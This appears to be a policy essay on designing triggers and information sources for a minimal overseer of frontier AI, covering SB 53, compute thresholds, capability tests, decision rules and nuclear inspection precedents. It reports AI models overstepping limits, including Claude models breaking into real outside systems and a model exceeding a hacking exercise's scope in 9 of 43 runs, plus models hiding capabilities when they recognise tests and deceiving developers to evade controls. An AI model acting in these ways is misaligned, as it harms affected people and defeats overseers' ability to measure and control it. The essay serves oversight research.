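Some of SB 53's duties do begin with an event. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and three of the four kinds require that harm has already occurred. The fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and materially raises the risk of catastrophe, requires no injury or damage. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) explains why requiring harm is a weakness. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon, or discover that a thief has copied the model's weights, and never learn what happened next. The paper proposes allowing escalation before harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and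 no single party can see both the danger and its results. The weapon case could easily meet all three conditions.

The wording also leaves room for evasion. Someone who used a model's advice to poison 40 people in each of 30 cities would cause 1,200 casualties, but perhaps no "single incident" would be large enough to count. A developer could argue that every fact its model supplied was already in a library, although much of the model's help to an amateur might come from assembling those facts and correcting mistakes.

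Wording based on harm holds up fairly well over time, since a death counts whatever technology causes it. Dollar thresholds hold up less well because inflation lowers their real value. At 3 per cent annual inflation, the $1 billion threshold would be worth about $550 million in today's money after 20 years.

### What "catastrophic" means in three states, and to Bostrom

New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same definition as California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the Illinois version "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. In its engrossed form, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same three kinds of conduct and the same three exclusions as SB 53. The laws differ mostly in what they require of developers. For example, the Illinois bill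 gives them 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. The Illinois law and New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both take effect on 1 January 2027.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey groups the three laws as legislation about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a reasonable defence of the laws as they stand, but it does not apply to a power to block.

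Lawmakers could easily have chosen a different casualty threshold. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required more than 100 casualties, according to a State Assembly committee analysis, and a later Assembly analysis gives the final figure as more than 50. New York moved in the same direction. An earlier version of its RAISE Act tied safety incidents to 100 or more casualties, and the final version adopted California's definition of an incident, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, also uses 100. American bills generally measure catastrophe in casualties or dollars, whereas the European Union also counts damage to infrastructure, rights and the environment, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

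All these figures are tiny beside Bostrom's measure of devastation:

| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage |
| Earlier draft of SB 53 | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage |
| Bostrom's devastation | 15% of humanity dead, or about 1.2 billion people | World GDP down by more than half for over a decade |

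Bostrom's figure for deaths is about 25 million times California's. The fall in world output he describes would cost more than $500 trillion over ten years, at least 500,000 times California's dollar figure.

Bostrom chose his threshold while asking what might justify much stronger global government, and California's legislators chose theirs to decide which risks companies must document. Neither threshold suits an overseer that can stop a release. California's is too low, because the overseer would deal with events that societies already survive and insure against. The crash of one airliner can kill more than 50 people, and the White House put the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, at about $10 billion. Bostrom's is too high, because the overseer would have no power over a weapon that might kill 100 million people.

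### Counting computation

SB 53 also uses a proxy, the amount of computation used in training. It applies only to frontier models, which it defines as broadly trained, general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Later training by the same developer counts towards the total. If 10,000 chips each performed 10^15 operations a second, they would take about 116 days to reach the threshold.

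New York, Illinois and a draft federal bill use the same figure, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

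This kind of trigger is easy to apply. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and an inspector can check it against chip records without knowing anything about weapons. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider these qualities when it recommends updates to the law's definitions each year: whether developers can find out early that the law covers them, whether the rule is simple, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

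But measuring computation cannot show that a company has discovered a capability. In the weapon case, the model's computation total is the same the day after the company discovers the danger as it was the day before.

Developers can also stay below a training-compute threshold through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one and gains much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original law covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computation when they answer a question, so the amount used in training understates what they can do. In September 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball described a similar loophole in biology to Wiblin. If DNA suppliers screened only orders longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of the genetic code), a buyer could order pieces of 49 from several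 suppliers and join them.

A fixed threshold can also cover too few models at first and too many later. The Biden administration first used 10^26 in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation reports that Grok 3 crossed it in February 2025, and that the research group Epoch AI has projected about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A rule meant for a handful of systems would then cover hundreds, many of them ordinary.

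Meanwhile, dangerous models can take less computation to train. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, put gains in algorithmic efficiency at about 400 per cent a year. If that means each operation achieves five times as much after a year, developers could match a 10^26 model with 2 × 10^25 operations one year later and 4 × 10^24 the year after, which is below even the European threshold. In a survey of state bills, Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the same two objections to SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in future and might need another law.

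The EU allows the European Commission to change its threshold as technology improves, and the Center for Data Innovation wants a federal agency to write a definition based on capabilities and keep it up to date. Either approach would stay useful longer than a fixed number. But letting an overseer change its own threshold raises Justice Côté's objection to the Canadian carbon law, that courts cannot enforce limits on a body that sets its own.

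Ball would regulate companies instead of models. He observes that developers update their models almost weekly, so it is hard to say what "the model" is, while a company lasts longer. SB 53 goes some way towards this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a revenue threshold can miss a well-funded start-up, which may train a very large model before it sells anything. Ball's proposal also has a more basic drawback for a minimal overseer, because supervising a company's research practices and internal processes covers much harmless activity, and the overseer would begin to look like a general regulator.

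Computation is still useful as a filter for deciding who must test their models and report the results, since a mistake there leads to some paperwork. But it is a poor reason to stop a particular model.

### Testing for the ability

A trigger can instead depend on what a model does in tests. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to implement the law, describes this approach as trusting the companies, which have much of the expertise, while letting public bodies check their claims.

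Anthropic's biology thresholds are an example of how companies have written such triggers. Under its 2025 policy, a model reached the lower threshold if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons of mass destruction. By 2026, the lower threshold concerned chemical and biological weapons that already exist, and the higher threshold concerned new ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report of the model's test results published in September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one.

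Anthropic released Opus 5.5 anyway. A trigger that copied the lower threshold and made no allowance for safeguards would have blocked a product on general sale. Drafters therefore have to decide whether the trigger depends on what a model could do or on what people can get it to do with safeguards in place. A model that reliably refuses to help with weapons does little harm, which is a reason to count safeguards, but safeguards can fail, and a thief who steals the weights can remove them. Under Google DeepMind's framework, as *The Law of Stop* describes it, the assessment of remaining risk includes the likelihood and consequences of such failures. An overseer might do best with two triggers, one for releasing a dangerous model and a stricter one for publishing its weights.

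*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) would define thresholds by expected harm, replacing the companies' varied wording. Its method divides each danger into representative scenarios, estimates the harm that would occur without AI, and then estimates how much AI adds. Test scores and the conditions of release are inputs to the estimate. This would let an overseer compare a weaker model that anyone can download with a stronger one behind safeguards. It also makes each decision depend on a long series of estimates, any of which a company could dispute.

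The developers, who have a product to sell, are currently the main ones applying these tests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes several American bills that would bring in outsiders. Ohio's bill of December 2025 would create a voluntary licence for independent verifiers. A federal draft of June 2026 would have a government centre license such verifiers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months.

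Words such as "significantly" in a threshold let a company decide that its model falls just short. The company can also rewrite the threshold, and SB 53 requires only that it publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A separate problem is that the tests themselves may be inaccurate.

A capability threshold can also drift if a company measures how much its new model helps an amateur compared with the models already on the market. Each release may add too little to cross the threshold, even though the tenth gives far more help than the first. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) avoided this by comparing the company's models with the tools available in 2021. SB 53 does something similar by excluding only information available from a source other than an AI model.

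A harder problem is that people can test only for dangers they have imagined. Nobody in the mousepox laboratory was testing for a virus that would kill vaccinated mice. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement about its higher threshold but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

The three kinds of trigger sort models quite differently:

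| Model | SB 53's harm wording | More than 10^26 operations | Tested capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model that gives serious weapon help | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Small distilled copy that gives the same help | Not covered, because it is not a "frontier model" | Not covered | Covered, if somebody tests it |
| Large model with no dangerous ability | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

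Only testing gets all three right, and only if someone has thought of the right test and run it on the small model.

### Listing the activity

The oldest of these approaches comes from the Acheson-Lilienthal report and avoids forecasts and tests of ability. In early 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson asked a small group how the world could control atomic energy. The public administrator David Lilienthal chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

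The Acheson-Lilienthal Report rejected the idea of letting nations run their own atomic plants under inspection. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Inspectors who found one would have to work out what its owners intended, and the owners could change their minds after the inspectors left.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed dividing atomic work into dangerous and safe activities. The dangerous activities were mining uranium and thorium, producing plutonium and enriched uranium in quantity, and using those materials to make weapons. An international Atomic Development Authority would carry out or control them. Nations and companies would have much more freedom to pursue the safe activities, which included the use of radioactive isotopes in medicine and research, small research reactors, and power reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which the report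 described as very hard to turn into a bomb.

Under this division, inspectors no longer needed to prove what anyone intended. While national enrichment plants were legal, finding one would start an argument about its owners' plans. Once only the authority could lawfully run such plants, the existence of any other plant was enough to serve as a warning. An inspector could apply the rule with some knowledge of engineering, without having to judge how many people might die.

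A state could still evade it by hiding a plant or by doing as much preparation as possible through activities classed as safe. Some parts of the list also held up better than others. It named uranium enrichment rather than the huge plants used for it in the 1940s, so it would also have covered the gas centrifuges that came later. But centrifuge plants are much easier to hide, so the warning would have become less reliable. The list of safe activities contained a clearer mistake. In 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear device made with reactor-grade plutonium, a mixture of isotopes much like the one the writers had hoped would make the fuel safe.

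The authority would have controlled a minimal number of activities, but the clear line required it to do a great deal itself. To keep dangerous work out of national hands, it would have owned mines and run factories around the world, most of them for peaceful purposes.

An equivalent for AI needs an activity that dangerous projects require and harmless ones can mostly avoid. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes classifying AI systems by three properties: autonomy, generality and high capability. Developers could build systems with one property fairly freely and systems with two under careful management, but nobody could build a system that fully combined all three. Newsom's November proposal includes a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems.

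It is harder to tell when a company has crossed either line than to spot an enrichment plant, because autonomy, generality and the share of research a company hands to its AI all come in degrees. A company where AI writes most of the code and people choose the experiments might or might not have crossed the line. The atomic division could rely on a physical bottleneck, since nobody can make a fission bomb without fissile material, but the training that makes a model good at medicine may also make it good at weapons. Narrower entries would be easier to enforce. For example, an inspector could detect violations of a rule against letting an AI agent operate a DNA synthesis machine without human approval. But such entries would omit anything their drafters had not foreseen.

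### How likely must the catastrophe be?

Except for a list of activities, each of these triggers leaves open how probable a catastrophe must be before the overseer acts. A simple decision rule gives an answer. Let p be the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe if the overseer allows it. Let B be everything society loses from a false alarm, when the overseer blocks a harmless model, and let M be the loss from a miss, when the overseer allows a model that causes a catastrophe. Assume for now that blocking a model removes the danger completely.

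If the overseer blocks the model, it makes a mistake only when the model is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p)B. If it allows the model, it makes a mistake only when the model is dangerous, and the expected cost is pM. Blocking is better when

pM > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to p > B/(B + M).

Suppose that blocking a harmless model costs $2 billion in lost sales, research and other benefits, and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, roughly 100,000 deaths at $10 million each. The overseer should then block any model whose chance of causing the catastrophe is above 2/1,002, which is about 0.2 per cent, or one in 500.

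The answer depends heavily on M. With B still at $2 billion, it runs from very demanding to almost nothing:

| Cost of a miss | Block when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| $1 billion, SB 53's figure | 67% |
| $10 billion | 17% |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% |
| $500 trillion, about Bostrom's measure | 0.0004% |

A judge who had to block models that posed a "foreseeable and material risk" could defend any of these thresholds. For harm that only just meets California's definition, blocking a model is worthwhile only if the catastrophe is more likely than not. For devastation in Bostrom's sense, a probability of four in a million would be enough to justify blocking. An official who treated human extinction as an infinite loss would have to block every model with any chance of causing it.

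A short list of harms therefore does not make interventions rare. By 2030 there may be 200 models above California's computation threshold, if Epoch AI's projection holds. Suppose the overseer's list has one item, trillion-dollar catastrophes, and an honest assessor gives each model a 0.3 per cent chance of causing one, independently of the rest. Under the rule, the overseer would block all 200, like a licensing body that refused every application. That would cost about $400 billion and prevent an expected loss of $600 billion, so each decision makes sense on these figures. But there is a 55 per cent chance that none of the 200 would have caused a catastrophe, in which case every block would have been a false alarm.

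The outcome also depends on how well anyone can tell 0.1 per cent from 0.3 per cent, since the first figure means releasing all 200 models and the second means blocking them. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests estimating the cost of severe AI risks in advance, much as the American government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. That would help with estimating M, but there is much less evidence for estimating p, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale. Companies would also have a strong incentive to exaggerate B, and people who fear AI would have a similar incentive to exaggerate M.

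The assumption that blocking removes the danger is also optimistic. If another developer would soon release an equally dangerous model, blocking might prevent only a fraction r of the expected harm. The rule then becomes p > B/(B + rM). With the same $2 billion and $1 trillion, and r at one tenth, the threshold rises from 0.2 to about 2 per cent. An overseer with only national authority should therefore intervene less often than a global one with the same evidence. Cheaper measures lower the threshold. If a short delay for further tests costs $20 million and would remove the danger, it is worth ordering at a probability of only 0.002 per cent.

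Founders who want interventions to be rare could write a minimum probability into the trigger. If they chose 5 per cent, the overseer would have to allow a model with a 4 per cent chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe, accepting an expected loss of $40 billion to avoid a $2 billion false alarm.

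## How would the overseer find out, and how much must it see?

A rule for weighing probabilities is of little use to an official who can't estimate them. In the weapon case, the developer knows far more about its model than anyone outside the company, and it may have reasons to keep quiet. A dangerous discovery can also come out of ordinary research, as the mousepox result did, in any laboratory that does related work. An overseer may therefore need to see almost everything, even if its powers are very narrow. How much it must see depends partly on how good its tests are, because an overseer with unreliable tests has to look closely at many harmless projects to find the dangerous one.

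### When most alarms are false

Suppose developers produce 1,000 models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. The overseer has a test that catches 95 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. On average, the results look like this:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9.5 | 99 | 108.5 |
| No alarm | 0.5 | 891 | 891.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

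Only 9.5 of the 108.5 alarms, about 9 per cent, are real, so a developer whose model has just failed the test can truthfully say that the model is probably harmless.

An alarm still raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 1 per cent to 9 per cent, and a clean result lowers it to about one in 1,800. An alarm is therefore a good reason to look further. Whether it justifies more than that depends on the decision rule and on how many dangerous models would cause a catastrophe.

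The overseer could give every flagged model a second test of the same accuracy. If the two tests make their errors independently, about 9 real alarms and 10 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. After a third test, about 90 per cent are. But each extra test can also clear dangerous models, so the average number missed rises from 0.5 after one test to about 1.4 after three. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because any test that relies on questions about viruses will probably flag a harmless model that discusses virology fluently. If the second test repeats all the errors of the first, the share of real alarms stays at 9 per cent.

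Filtering models before testing can help more. Suppose the overseer tests only models above a computation threshold, which leaves 100, including all 10 dangerous ones. The same test then produces 9.5 real alarms and 9 false ones. But if three of the dangerous models are small distilled copies, the filter removes them and nobody tests them.

In searches for real incidents, hits can be far rarer than this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. To look for more cases, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same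 four incidents and nothing else as serious, or one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Human reviewers spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 400 working years.

An earlier, much smaller search had found only three of the incidents. Anthropic discovered the fourth after it noticed that a set of transcripts was missing while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. An outsider can therefore help a company find incidents it missed just by asking for records.

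### What the tests can show so far

In the example, the overseer knew how often its test was wrong. Nobody knows this for tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because researchers can't check the results against models that have caused catastrophes. They can, however, measure whether a model helps people with the practical work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The tasks resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. About 5 per cent of the participants who had help from AI models completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those who had only the internet. The difference was not significant.

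This is only partly reassuring about the models of mid-2025. With so few people succeeding, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the success rate about seven times in ten. The participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, which could reflect a modest benefit or chance. The results also came out months after the trial ended, when developers had already released stronger models. An overseer that waited for evidence of this quality would usually be judging a model that its developer had replaced.

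Tests also become less reliable if models can recognise them. Anthropic concedes in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of July, that they might have stronger covert capabilities, and be aware of being tested more often, than it believes. Suppose half of the 10 dangerous models in the example recognise the test and hide what they can do. The overseer then catches fewer than 5 of them but still gets 99 false alarms, so fewer than 5 per cent of its alarms are real.

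Testing can also cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual commercial safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of the 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. An overseer with its own laboratory would need to secure it at least as well as the companies secure theirs.

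Because a single test establishes so little, companies combine tests with staff surveys, monitoring records and expert judgement in long arguments about risk. METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments show how much a reviewer's conclusions depend on what it is allowed to see. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the company's models at the time were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate to show this. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests.

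*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, gives METR's judgement of a different danger, that models might do catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to do this. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

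Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples the company withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an overseer that read only the published report would have formed too favourable a view. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, although Jurkovic and colleagues say the company redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions.

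METR later had much wider access when it reviewed the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If an overseer's powers had depended on that threshold being crossed, this unresolved question would have determined whether it could act at all. In a companion assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the evidence might help other developers move faster. An overseer would need to see such evidence, even though decisions based on secret evidence are harder to justify.

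### The cryptography discovery of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced a capability discovery that affects nearly everyone who uses the internet. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects online communication. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies described no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to switch their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

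The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. This was close to ideal compared with the mousepox case. The companies were deliberately testing what their models could do in cryptography, so they knew what they had found, and they chose to report it.

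Telling everyone else was harder. Even security experts struggled to judge the danger that week, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*. On the Monday, Anthropic had published a different, theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves. On the Wednesday, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, cited disclosures by AI companies and urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their switch. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. Bitcoin's price plunged as investors tried to make sense of the news.

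Washington and the companies chose whom to brief on the details. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's cyber security agency heard about the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and that its technology chief referred people to the NSA when they asked who had made the discovery. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a post in which Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said that he had been briefed but could not give all the details. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affected anything that used RSA or elliptic curves, two very common kinds of encryption.

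This discovery may not have fallen within a minimal overseer's mandate. It fits none of the four kinds of incident that developers must report under SB 53, since it had injured nobody and no model had deceived its developer. To cover it, an overseer's list would need an entry such as "a practical method of breaking widely used cryptography", and somebody would have to decide how practical a method must be to count.

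If there had been such an entry, the overseer would have added little to the reporting itself, because both companies came forward anyway, but it could have compared their reports. The companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, and the overlap would help to show how many neither has found. Suppose one company had found six weaknesses and the other four, with two in common. The second company would then have found a third of the first company's weaknesses. If it had found the same share of all the weaknesses, its four would be about a third of the total, so there would be about 12. Together the companies would have found eight, leaving about four unfound. If they had searched in similar ways, they would have tended to find the same easy weaknesses, and the true total would be higher.

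An overseer above nations could also have warned all its members on the same day, instead of leaving each to depend on its relations with Washington. But if it briefed officials in 50 countries on the method, the small chances of a leak in each would add up, just as the 50 jurisdictions' small chances of failure did. Most members would need only a warning to change their encryption, so the overseer could keep the method itself to a few specialists.

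If a finder in this case had stayed silent, no missing shipment or test explosion would have revealed the discovery, and the victims might never have learned why their secrets were getting out. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States also do research. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of reading it later, so each month of silence would give a hostile finder another month of messages to decrypt.

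A government could also make a discovery and keep it secret. For years the NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for espionage without telling the company. Thieves then took the tool that exploited the flaw. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and a group published the tool the next month. Other attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, and in the NotPetya attack. An overseer that depended on the US government for information would probably not have known about the flaw until the theft.

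### Who would tell the overseer?

The least intrusive way for the overseer to learn of a discovery is for the finder to report it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. This gives the state information about more than released products, but the companies still write the summaries. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the firms that rent out computing power, warns that self-reports may be unreliable because AI companies have growing incentives to obscure their results.

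Those incentives can be large. Suppose that reporting a discovery would cost a company $500 million in delays and lost sales, and that the chance of anyone finding out if it stayed silent is 5 per cent. A purely self-interested company would report only if the penalty for silence were above $10 billion. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Companies have other reasons to be honest, as the cryptography case shows, but an overseer that relies on honesty will learn the least about the companies it has most reason to worry about.

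Whistleblowers raise the chance of exposure. If 20 people know about a discovery and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. The penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile then falls from $10 billion to about $780 million. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it covers only staff whose work concerns such risks, and the person who notices may be a researcher in another team.

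This source may weaken as AI does more of the research. If a model finds the dangerous result and only three people read its output, the chance that one of them speaks is 14 per cent. The people who know may also all be loyal to the same employer or afraid of the same government, in which case their decisions would hardly be independent.

Embedded evaluators can find problems without waiting for someone to report them. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and he now wants legislation to include them.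 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted lighter scrutiny in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. A law could prevent companies from revoking access by giving evaluators a right to stay and letting the overseer choose them, but it would still be hard to find enough people who understand frontier models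 and have no friends who build them.

Bank supervision is also a less reassuring precedent than it sounds, because people with excellent access can still misjudge what they see. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they found. Embedded staff would also see more than a minimal overseer needs, since they learn about everything from product plans to personnel disputes, and almost none of that is on the list.

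Companies that supply computing power would see much less. Heim and colleagues compare them to banks, which must identify their customers and report suspicious payments. From billing records and basic technical data, a provider can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running an existing one, and how much computation it has used. This could expose a developer that trained a model above a threshold without declaring it. The Biden administration planned to require American providers to report when foreign customers trained powerful models, but President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

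A computing provider cannot see what kind of data a customer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. In the case of the cryptographic weaknesses, it would have seen only another large workload. Some developers own their data centres or have close ties to the firms that own them, so a provider's report may amount to another self-report. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing, which would make the rule harder to avoid but would not make the reporter more independent.

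Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon" is an extreme case, meant to illustrate what reliable preventive policing might require. Everyone would wear a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the recordings as they arrived and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who could question the wearer or send help. Less surveillance than this might not prevent catastrophe in the "easy nukes" scenario.

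Even with this much surveillance, the base-rate problem remains. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, it would raise 8,000 false alarms daily in a world of 8 billion people. With one real attempt a year, officers would investigate about 2.9 million innocent people for every guilty one. Advanced AI currently requires far less surveillance, because the strongest models need expensive chips in large buildings. Bostrom recommends similarly targeted measures for biology, such as background checks and monitoring for staff in certain laboratories.

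| Source of information | What the overseer would learn | Would it have exposed a silent finder of the cryptographic weaknesses? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Whatever the company sends | No |
| Whistleblowers | What an employee knows and decides to reveal | Only if somebody spoke |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, tests and training | Probably, but only at companies that had them |
| Compute providers | The size and type of workloads | No |
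| General surveillance | Nearly everything people do | Perhaps, if the software understood the mathematics |

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

International inspectors have faced the same choice between a narrow view and a wide one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Before 1991, its routine inspections concentrated on the material a state had declared, at agreed points within declared sites. Inspectors counted and measured the material, and if the amounts matched the state's records, they reported that none was missing.

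Iraq passed these inspections. Inspectors regularly checked reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on uranium enrichment elsewhere on the site. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. That June, acting on intelligence from governments, a team chased and photographed a convoy while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The convoy was carrying calutrons, enormous magnetic devices for enriching uranium. The inspectors found a weapons programme that had employed thousands of people.

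The earlier inspectors had reported accurately on what they were allowed to check. The IAEA could legally request special inspections of other places, but it had little reason to do so without information about undeclared sites. An AI overseer that tested only released models would be in much the same position, since both companies in the cryptography case made their discoveries with unreleased models.

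The North Korean case showed that better measurements could reveal some undeclared work. In 1992, chemical analysis of samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency had strong evidence of a false declaration but could not learn how much plutonium was missing.

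In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access in states that accept it. These states must also declare uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and certain research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often on 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples that may reveal particles from undeclared work. About 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force, but it remains voluntary, so the states that cause most concern can refuse it or stop applying it, which Iran did in 2021.

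The Protocol limits this wider view. The agency may not "mechanistically or systematically" verify everything a state declares under it. Inspectors request access to answer particular questions or settle inconsistencies, and states can shield commercial secrets and other sensitive information during a visit. An AI overseer could copy this by asking many developers for reports with fairly little detail and reserving deep inspections for reports that did not make sense. Random visits to a few other developers would make it riskier to submit a plausible but false report.

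Wider access also helps an overseer identify false alarms. In 2002, American officials claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and cited its purchases of aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges. Inspectors returned that November with broad powers, examined the sites and the tubes, and concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own investigators later confirmed the inspectors' findings. With narrower access, the inspectors would have found it much harder to show that the claim was false.

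### Showing only that a line has been crossed

Technical methods might let an overseer learn whether someone has crossed a threshold without learning much else. Nuclear experts have worked on this for decades, because a state that is dismantling warheads will not show inspectors how it designed them. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to measure the contents of a sealed container. The equipment's computer compared the secret measurements with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and showed inspectors only a green or a red light. The three parties never used the system in real inspections. Both sides also had to trust the equipment, since the warhead's owner might fear that it leaked secrets and the inspector might fear that the owner had rigged the light.

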